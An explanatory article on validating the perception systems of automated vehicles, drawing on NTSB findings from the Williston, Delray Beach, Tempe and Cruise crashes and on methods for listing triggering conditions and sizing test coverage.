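# Validating the Perception of Automated Vehicles: Testing on Rare Conditions and Deploying in Stages

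## What perception does in an automated vehicle and why it is hard to validate

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software detects the road only through sensors, mainly cameras, radar (which sends out radio waves) and lidar (which sends out laser pulses). The perception system consists of these sensors and the pattern-recognition software that turns their signals into a list of what is around the vehicle. The list includes other vehicles, people, lanes and traffic lights, each with a position and, if it moves, a speed. The vehicle's actions depend on this list, so if a truck is missing from it, the vehicle drives as though the lane were empty.

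Before the public rides in an automated vehicle or walks in front of it, its developers have to show that its perception is good enough, including in low sun, in fog, and in work zones unlike any they have seen before. This is harder for perception than for most parts of a car because developers train the recognition software on examples rather than writing it line by line.

### From sensor signal to braking

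Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane ahead of an automated vehicle on a fast road. The vehicle is 100 metres from the truck and approaching at 25 metres per second (90 km/h).

In the most common design, the software is a chain of separate modules. The chain runs from sensing, through perception and localisation (working out where the vehicle is), to planning and then control of the steering, throttle and brakes. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who test or study automated driving systems, and 80% of them worked on modular ones.

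A camera records the back of the truck in colour and at high resolution, and for that reason it is also the sensor that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance. Software has to estimate that from geometry, for example from how large the truck appears. Cameras do badly with too little light and with too much: *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, a 2025 review of *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025)

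 fusion techniques, names night driving and glare from direct sunlight. Bad weather also lowers the contrast of the image and adds noise, according to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in adverse weather.

Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. The round trip to an object 100 metres away takes about two thirds of a microsecond. Many echoes together form a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which the truck's rear is a flat upright patch. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, leaving fewer points in the cloud, and absorptive surfaces return little light.

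Radar measures range, angle and speed. Darkness hardly affects it, and it copes with bad weather far better than the other two sensors. However, its resolution is coarse, and *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists further weaknesses: faint reflections from pedestrians, false detections on metallic objects and lower sensitivity to stationary objects. Although radar measures speed well, speed cannot distinguish the stopped truck from the bridge and guard rail behind it. Radio waves can also bounce off a second surface and produce a "ghost" target where there is nothing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its catalogue of how the three sensors fail.

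Since the weaknesses differ, many developers combine the sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, calls the combination of all three indispensable and cameras alone insufficient in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its mileage is good evidence that the combination can work, but much weaker evidence about cameras alone, because Waymo's own vehicles do not drive that way. Fusion also makes one part of testing harder because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, it can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. A vehicle may therefore test well even if its camera contributes almost nothing.

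Recognition comes next, starting with detection. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, marks the regions of the sensor data that probably contain an object and gives each a confidence score. Classification labels each object, for example as "truck" or "pedestrian". Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, so that the software can treat them as one object and work out how it moves.

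The planning module can calculate the time to collision, which in this simple case is the distance divided by the closing speed, or 100 / 25 = 4 seconds. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 25² / (2 × 6), or about 52 metres, to stop. That leaves 48 metres, or a little under two seconds, for the perception system to detect the truck and the planner to act. These numbers are only an illustration, and a wet road would leave less time. Losing the truck in a single image does little harm because the tracker can fill in the missing detection, but losing it for two seconds causes a crash.

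A perception system can fail to report a real object, which is a miss or false negative, or report an object that is not there, which is a false alarm or false positive. Developers can trade one error against the other by changing the confidence score above which a detection counts. A lower threshold gives fewer misses, but the vehicle brakes more often for shadows and nonexistent objects, and a driver behind may run into it.

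### Who is there to catch a miss

When perception misses something, the consequences depend on whether a person is watching the road. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

Driver assistance, Level 2, steers and controls the speed, but the human driver must remain fully engaged at all times, as NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts it. If the software misses the truck, the driver is supposed to brake. In driverless operation, Level 4, the automation does the whole driving task within set limits and no human is responsible for watching the road. (Level 3 lies between them: the automation drives, and a person must take over when it requests this.)

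The SAE levels describe roles. In SAE's example, someone who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Driver assistance is designed to have a human backstop, but the driver may not be watching the road at a given moment. A safe record at Level 2 reflects the software and drivers together, so it does not show how often the software alone would have hit something.

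Without a driver, the vehicle needs another backstop, such as a second sensor or an independent check on the planned path. Driverless taxi companies also employ remote assistants, who advise the vehicle from a distance when its software is uncertain. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driverless taxi services are not currently viable without remote assistants, except within very narrow limits. He also notes that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene. A vehicle approaching the stopped truck has only four seconds, and it would not request help at all if its software had missed the truck.

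The "set limits" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also includes geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD makes validation more manageable, since a taxi that never leaves one warm city needs no evidence of how it performs in snow. But it does not remove surprises, because low sun occurs in every city and a truck can shed its load on any street.

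### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system is built as specified, from validation, which checks that it is fit for the road. A developer might specify that a detector must find 99% of the trucks in a collection of images, and verify that it does. But if none of the images shows an overturned truck, the detector could pass and still be unfit for the road because it misses overturned trucks.

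European law provides one benchmark for "fit". The European Commission considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher for occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This benchmark applies to the whole vehicle in traffic, so a perception system's score on a set of images does not directly show whether the vehicle meets it.

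Two international standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where every part works as built but the result is still dangerous. For example, low sun can wash a truck out of the camera image. The sun is then a triggering condition, which is a condition in the world that sets off this kind of hazardous failure. Most of the difficulty in validating perception comes from functional insufficiencies.

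Testers of conventional software start from the specification. If a program must limit brake pressure to a stated value, the tester tries inputs just below and just above that value and reads the code that handles them. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "truck". Defining it as a large box on wheels would exclude an empty flatbed and a car transporter but include a caravan. Developers therefore give the network thousands of labelled examples from which to learn the regularities. These examples take the place of a written specification, so testers have no document they can read through for gaps.

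A perception system's errors depend on its training data. Koopman reports that his team found an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently not been trained on scenes with rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothes. Code review could not have caught the problem because it did not come from a coding mistake.

In this field, an edge case is a condition that is rare on the road or under-represented in the training data, so the system may handle it wrongly. A condition can meet one of these criteria without the other. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) mentions an earlier scheme that classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. The paper proposes defining edge cases, which it calls corner cases,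 by the training data instead. A sensor sample x with correct label y is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data.

Out-of-distribution inputs are sensor data unlike the data on which the software was trained. They include two kinds of corner case. In a semantic corner case, the scene looks familiar but contains something new. In a co-variate corner case, the things in the scene are familiar but the whole input looks different. Cityscapes, for example, is a collection of street images without bad weather or aeroplanes. For a network trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case and fog would be a co-variate one.

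Familiar objects in new combinations also cause problems. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A vehicle should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it. A perception system may not learn this difference even if its training data contain many people, poles and stop signs. Each such combination is unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk is considerable.

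Koopman says that any mistake made without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This definition is useful for answering companies that excuse an incident as a rare event, but it identifies edge cases only after the vehicle has failed. The definition by Schmidt and colleagues can in principle be applied beforehand, but under it fog stops being a corner case once it is in the training data, whether or not the network has learned to cope with it. A tester needs to know both what the training data covered and how the network behaves.

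Repairs also make perception hard to validate. In conventional software, a programmer can often change one function and trace which others depend on it. A neural network has no separate component for detecting trucks. Training it on new examples of overturned trucks adjusts numbers that also affect the detection of buses and pedestrians, so a repair can change behaviour anywhere, and earlier test results no longer strictly apply to the new version. Developers can repeat the old tests, but this only checks the cases those tests contain. Koopman also warns that retraining on an edge case sometimes fails to correct it, and he speculates that end-to-end learning is part of the reason.

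### Systems without a separate object list

An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with a single network that maps sensor data to driving actions. Developers like the design because it needs fewer hand-written rules and has no interfaces between modules to maintain.

Perception is harder to test in a pure end-to-end system than in a modular one. With a modular system, a tester can play a recording of a stopped truck and check whether "truck, 100 metres" appears in the object list. A pure end-to-end system returns only a steering angle and a speed, or a path. If it fails to brake, the network may have missed the truck, or it may have detected the truck but misjudged the distance. Even if the vehicle slows correctly, it may have been responding to a speed limit sign.

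Liao and colleagues found testing practices consistent with this. Of the 20 or so respondents who worked on end-to-end systems, 65% used black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, and 50% used grey-box testing, which has partial access to the system's internals. None used white-box testing, which has full access. The group is small and three quarters of it came from research institutes, so the percentages are weak evidence about industry practice. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that white-box testing of neural networks in general is an open problem. A modular perception network is just as opaque internally, but a person can compare its output with the road.

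Waymo has prominently criticised the pure design. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told the news outlet Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a vehicle on the road has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo competes with companies that favour single networks, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

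Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also produces an explicit set of objects and road elements as an intermediate step, and a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path. Testers can therefore check a list of objects, but the list may not show everything the driving decision depends on. The later stages also receive embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries that people cannot read, so a truck can be on the list while the decision is based on something else. Checking the list is still useful, but it cannot replace testing the whole vehicle.

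Validation follows a rough order. Developers list the conditions that might make the perception system fail and reproduce them in altered images, in simulation or on a test track. They score the results, giving most weight to errors that would change how the vehicle drives, and consider them alongside evidence from real roads. If the combined evidence is strong enough, they release the system in stages, first to a few vehicles or a narrow ODD. They then respond to the failures that appear and add the conditions behind them to the list.

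## What investigators found in crashes with crossing trucks and pedestrians

Crash investigations can reveal conditions that defeat a perception system, and they are among the few public records of what such a system registered, second by second, before a collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained data from the vehicles in three of the four crashes described here. It determines probable causes and does not assign legal fault. The fourth crash involved a driverless taxi, and the taxi's operator commissioned the technical investigation.

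### Williston, 2016: bright sky or design scope

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's lanes. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver.

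There was time to react, since the truck could have been in view for up to 10.4 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car's log contains no sign that the software registered the truck in that time as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The collision warning did not sound, the automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph.

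Some weeks later, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. If that is right, the triggering condition was poor contrast, and the system might have braked for the same trailer under a darker sky.

The NTSB concluded instead that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. The collision warning and emergency braking were meant for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane.

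According to NHTSA's report on the crash, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera's processing chip classified vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a true target for it. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car, but this truck was crossing the car's path. Automatic braking also required the camera and radar to agree.

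NHTSA then tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track. Both cars avoided collisions in most rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed the road ahead or turned left across the car's path. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking systems, and none said that its systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. The agency found no defect because the Tesla performed as designed and matched the state of the art.

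The track tests are the best evidence in this dispute because they show that cars of this kind could fail with a crossing vehicle whatever the sky behind it looked like. They do not quite rule out Tesla's explanation, however. According to the NTSB, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, if both the camera and the radar detected it. The car could therefore, in principle, have braked for the trailer without recognising it as a truck, but poor contrast might have kept the camera from detecting the trailer, or the radar might have failed to detect it.

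The known lighting conditions neither confirm nor rule out Tesla's claim about contrast. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. But a sun behind the car lights up the side of the trailer facing it, and a sunlit white panel can be about as bright as the sky. The images investigators recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody can measure the contrast in the scene.

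The two explanations call for different tests. If contrast was the problem, a developer should collect images of pale trailers against pale skies and measure how many of the trailers the detector misses. If the detector was not designed to handle crossing trucks, it could pass every lighting test on the rear ends of trucks and still fail to respond to a trailer across the road.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which resulted from overreliance on the automation. Its probable cause finding does not mention the camera or radar. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time. The NTSB listed the design that allowed this as a contributing factor.

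### Delray Beach, 2019: a second trailer

A very similar crash happened on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway at about 11 mph to cross a divided highway, and a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot engaged drove into the side of its trailer at 69 mph (111 km/h). Again the car passed underneath, losing its roof, and the driver died. It was 6:17 a.m., a few minutes before civil twilight began. The weather was clear, and there was no artificial lighting near the intersection.

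This time, video from the car shows the truck crossing in the driver's forward view. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. Tesla told the investigators that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat. The camera and radar detections never matched. Tesla also said that the collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic.

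The Model 3 did "not consistently" detect the trailer, whereas the log from Williston held no trace of the truck. This suggests that the Model 3's camera software detected the trailer but lost it again, or never tracked it long enough to count it as a threat. The published account does not list the individual detections, so readers cannot tell how close the car came to braking.

The trailer at Williston was in full afternoon sun, while the one at Delray Beach was in near darkness. A bright sky cannot explain the Delray Beach crash, and it is a less convincing explanation for Williston because both crashes involved a trailer side-on to the car, a road with cross traffic, and a braking system built for rear-end collisions. Darkness may still have made detection harder at Delray Beach, as brightness may have at Williston. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into Tesla crashes in glare and fog, so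 the effect of light on these cameras remained unresolved. But anyone who had responded to Williston only by collecting images of bright skies would have been poorly prepared for Delray Beach.

Tesla had told owners in the manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended for limited-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the car did not enforce this. After the first crash, in Williston, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they were designed. Tesla instead changed how the car warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel, and a similar crash followed.

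Those warnings could not have helped at Delray Beach. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first warning was due after about 25 seconds. A restriction by road type would have applied from the start, because 34 roads and driveways joined the highway along the 5-mile stretch around the crash site.

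In another investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot is safe on undivided roads too if the driver stays attentive. This argument is consistent with how the SAE levels assign roles, but it relies on sustained attention, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, as it had at Williston. This time it also listed two contributing factors: Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

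### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

The sensors worked in the Tempe crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The vehicle was a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras all around. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

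The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. From then on the software tracked something at her position, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
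| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The predictions were so bad because Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Calculating an object's sideways speed requires at least two observations of it. The speed is the change in position divided by the time between observations, or (y₂ − y₁) / (t₂ − t₁), where y is the position across the road. After each change in classification, the software had only one position and could not calculate a speed.

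The software then relied on its assumptions about objects of that class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. For most of the approach, the software predicted that the woman would either stand still or move along the next lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so neither called for braking.

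Correctly classifying the pedestrian would have helped only to a limited extent, because the software was not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from her observed movement, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough.

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later that was no longer possible, and the software identified an emergency. It then took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. When it ended, the car was still on course to hit her. The design allowed hard braking only if this could prevent the collision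 altogether, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown before hitting her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows the effect of these rules. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and had roughly 22 metres left. Braking immediately at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 metres per second (18 mph). But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would not have reached full braking in time and would have hit her at around 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking that could only make a collision less severe, and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

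The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. One reason was that the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This is fairly strong evidence that a simpler system could have helped, although the test doesn't show how often the same system would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

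The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and it found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had cut the crew from two people to one.

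Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its class changed. Uber told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging for this one case, but Uber ran the simulation itself, the new software contained other changes, and the engineers already knew about the crash. A fairer test would use examples the engineers had never seen of people pushing bicycles, wheelchairs or shopping trolleys.

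### San Francisco, 2023: a collision misread

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

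In a technical report commissioned by Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent traced the second movement to the software, which had misclassified the first impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car responded by pulling out of traffic, which is sensible after a scrape from another vehicle but terrible when a person is under the car. Exponent also found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the side cameras after the impact, but the software did not classify or track her.

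A human driver might also have failed to avoid the first impact, given how suddenly the woman landed in front of the taxi. The most important failure for validation came afterwards, when the car, as in Tempe, did not act on what its software had registered a moment earlier. The woman had been directly in front of the car and had not walked away, so the safe assumption was that she was still there. The taxi also had no one in the driver's seat to stop it.

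Testers cannot find this problem with a scenario test that ends at impact and scores whether the car hit anything. They have to let the scenario continue and check whether the vehicle stays where it is.

### Working out which part failed

To decide what to test, it helps a developer to determine whether the sensor, the classifier, the design scope, the planner or the human supervision failed in each of the four crashes. Often several of them did. Calling all four perception failures is partly accurate, but too general to guide testing.

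One way to separate these failures is to replace one stage's output with the correct answer and ask whether the crash would still have happened. In the Tempe crash, if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian from 5.2 seconds onwards, it could have worked out her speed and braked gently. Keeping her tracking history when the label changed might also have been enough, even if the labels were wrong. If only the planner had improved, the car would still have hit her, but at a lower speed. The classification and tracking failure therefore did more to cause the collision, while the planner's rules mostly affected how hard it was. Developers can run this comparison in simulation if they have kept the recordings.

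A suspected sensor failure needs a physical test that uses a real trailer or a good replica in the lighting in question and saves the raw signals. If the Williston car had stored its last few seconds of video, the argument about the sky's role in the crash might have ended within weeks.

Testers can find classifier failures in recordings of real traffic if they track each object over time. In Tempe, the software reported an object at the woman's position for more than five seconds, so it would have scored well on a test of detection alone. Testers also need to check how often the object's label changes and how each change affects its predicted path.

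The first check of design scope is much simpler. Someone can drive to a highway with cross traffic and try to switch the system on. If it comes on, either the system must be able to handle crossing trucks or the developer must have good reason to think the driver will handle them.

Engineers can test a planner in simulation by giving it a perfect object list in which a pedestrian suddenly appears 22 metres ahead, then checking how it brakes. Uber's one-second delay would have been obvious in such a test. The delay was deliberate, so a reviewer had to judge whether the operator could be relied on to intervene during it.

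Better image recognition cannot show whether drivers or operators keep watching the road. Developers have to observe them over long, uneventful trips and measure how long they look away. On the Tempe trip, the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber could have discovered this habit before anyone was hurt.

### Why four crashes do not give a rate

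These reports don't show how often such failures occur. Two Teslas drove under crossing trailers within three years, but nobody has published how many times a truck crossed in front of a Tesla on Autopilot during that period. The system might have missed very few of those trucks, or it might have missed nearly all of them, with drivers braking or the trucks clearing the road in time. When a driver brakes for a truck the software missed, there is usually no report. Investigators also tend to choose crashes that are fatal or involve new technology, so their cases are not a random sample of failures.

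In its Williston investigation, NHTSA calculated that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This figure covers all miles driven before and after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it cannot show how safe the cars were under Autopilot or how they dealt with crossing trucks. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers report both crashes and the miles driven with systems like Autopilot switched on, because a crash rate cannot be calculated without the mileage.

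Uber's extensive test driving gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. In the preceding 18 months, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test vehicle. Yet operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians outside crosswalks, and their training covered the situation. Uber could have gotten a more useful number from its logs by counting how often the software changed its classification of a person crossing the road and lost track of that person's path as a result, even on trips where nobody was hurt.

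## Listing the conditions to test and estimating what the list misses

The crashes in Williston, Delray Beach, Tempe and San Francisco give testers a few conditions to start with, such as a trailer across the road or a person pushing a bicycle far from a crosswalk. A test list drawn only from crash records would be skewed, because most of those records describe human drivers. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, notes that a situation can be trivial for a person and hard for an automated vehicle, or the reverse. Developers therefore also search the operational design domain (ODD) for difficult conditions before they cause a crash.

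### Searching the ODD for triggering conditions

An ODD such as "city streets up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow" is too broad to search all at once, so engineers divide it into dimensions. Zhu uses six layers: the road network, roadside objects, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information such as a mobile data connection. Within a layer, a problem may come from something being present or absent (a missing lane marking), from how it behaves (a cyclist making hand signals) or from how two things interact (an oncoming car overtaking a stopped one).

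Under ISO 21448, developers should look for triggering conditions, which depend on the vehicle as much as on the road. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a lidar. Stickers on a traffic sign are harmless to a vehicle that gets its sign information from a map, but they can cause errors once an update makes it read signs by camera. A list of triggering conditions therefore applies to one version of one system, and developers have to revise it when the system changes.

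Zhu's own search method works backwards from bad manoeuvres. In one scene, the vehicle should keep its speed as it passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane on a bridge. Applying guide words such as "too late", "too little" and "falsified" to this manoeuvre produces wrong ones, including stopping, which is dangerous here because another vehicle is following. Experts then fill in a table with a row for each thing in the scene and a column for each stage of the software. For each cell, they ask how that thing could make that stage cause the stop. For example, the slope of the bridge might produce radar echoes that look like an obstacle. The software might also fail to separate the cyclist from a bike rack he is touching, and report a vehicle standing across the lane.

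In four workshops, 16 developers and test engineers applied this method to ten scenes from 192 minutes of video filmed in Hamburg and listed 122 conditions. Most concerned perception. Moving road users and temporary changes to the road came up most often, and some conditions were quite specific, such as a truck driving ahead with its rear open. These conditions are only suspicions until a test confirms them. The method also has no natural end. One participant said it was sometimes hard to decide when they were "done" with a scenario, and Zhu accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete.

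### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for that vehicle. Light rain is known and not hazardous if the vehicle has passed its tests in light rain. A pale trailer in low sun is known and hazardous if tests show that the camera misses it. An overturned truck is unknown and hazardous if the developer has not thought of it and the detector would miss it. The fourth area covers unknown situations that are not hazardous, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume whom the software would recognise anyway.

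Developers want both hazardous areas to be small. For a known hazard, they can improve the system or remove the condition from the ODD. Unknown hazards have to be found first, and testing reveals some of them. In the process Zhu describes, the vehicle has to pass ordinary scenarios before testers add suspected triggering conditions to them. If it fails an ordinary scenario, that scenario may contain an unlisted triggering condition, which engineers then diagnose and add to the list.

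A developer can use how often new hazards turn up to estimate how many are still unknown. Nobody can count the unknown ones directly, because a hazard stops being unknown as soon as someone describes it.

### Sorting by level or by training data

A list of several hundred conditions needs to be organised. An established taxonomy sorts corner cases by the level at which something is unusual. Schmidt and colleagues summarise it before proposing their own.

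| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel (sensor) | Values in the sensor data | An overexposed image |
| Domain | The appearance of the whole input | Fog, or an unfamiliar town |
| Object | A thing of a kind absent from the training data | An unfamiliar animal |
| Scene | The number or place of familiar things | Traffic lights carried on a truck |
| Scenario (sequence) | A pattern over time | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a car |

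The levels help developers plan by showing what kind of test material they need. A single image is enough to test overexposure, but testing a sequence requires several seconds of recording. A tester with only single images from Tempe could not have seen the software lose the woman's path.

Schmidt and colleagues replace the five levels with regions where the training data are sparse, using the two kinds of corner case described earlier. Pixel and domain cases become co-variate corner cases, and object cases become semantic ones. Whether a scene case counts as a corner case depends on the network. Traffic lights on a truck are a problem for a network that has learned to associate them with junctions, but may not be a corner case for one that does not use location.

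Training data can have gaps between familiar conditions. Koopman gives the example of a road that is damp after rain, which may resemble neither the "dry" nor the "wet" examples in the data. A person working through a list of conditions could easily miss it because dry and wet would both be checked off.

The definition works less well for sequences of events. When a child is hidden behind a parked car, the image may look entirely normal, but the child could step into the road. Schmidt and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so a developer who adopts their definition still needs a separate list of sequences.

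### Small domains and cube-shaped obstacles

Another approach is to make the ODD small enough to search thoroughly. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) divides the ODD into small pieces called micro-ODDs and derives tests for each piece. The test vehicle was a shunting locomotive in a simulation of a Munich rail yard, so the results apply only in part to road vehicles. The locomotive only had to drive from a dead-end track to another track, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

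The obstacles were plain cubes with edges from 0.5 metres, the smallest object the locomotive has to detect, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. Schäfer and Cichon argue that a simple decision to stop depends on whether something is in the way, whatever it is. Cubes of many sizes can also stand in for the objects that a catalogue of people, animals and lost cargo would inevitably leave out.

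The tests covered eight variants of the route, each run with six cube sizes and once with no cube, for a total of 56 runs. The lidar software detected cubes smaller than 2 metres. Detection became intermittent at about 2 metres, and the software missed larger cubes because its default settings did not group their lidar points into one object. Few people would have listed a wagon-sized block as a difficult obstacle. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track because its map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points and got the curves wrong. In one run with no cube, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

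Cubes would reveal less about a car, which has to distinguish a pedestrian at the kerb, who may step out, from a litter bin. A camera network trained on pictures of real objects might also detect every cube and still miss a person in dark clothing. The method is better suited to testing the basic ability to detect a solid object in the vehicle's path, which the two Teslas failed to do when trailers crossed in front of them.

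### How many combinations to test

Conditions also occur together, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all. A modest list of 6 kinds of weather, 5 lighting states, 8 road types, 10 object types and 5 speeds would give 6 × 5 × 8 × 10 × 5 = 12,000 combinations.

Some combinations make no sense, so a developer can remove them. Zhu checked 12 difficult conditions against 16 ordinary driving scenarios and found that 94 of the 192 pairs were compatible. If about half of the 12,000 combinations remained, that would still be far too many for a test track, especially since each needs several runs.

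Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different dimensions occurs together in at least one test. The list above contains 453 such pairs, for example "fog with a cyclist" or "night with a roundabout". Each test covers ten of them because it has one value for each of the five dimensions. Object type and road type have the most values, and they form 10 × 8 = 80 pairs. A single test can contain only one of these 80 pairs, so the developer needs at least 80 tests, which is less than 1% of the full 12,000.

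Pairwise coverage works well when faults depend on one or two values, as many bugs in conventional software do. But a perception failure may depend on three values. For instance, a camera might miss a pale trailer only when the sun is low and the road is wet enough to reflect it. There are 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 combinations of weather, light and object, so 80 tests can cover at most 27% of them. To cover every combination of three values, the developer would need at least 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 tests.

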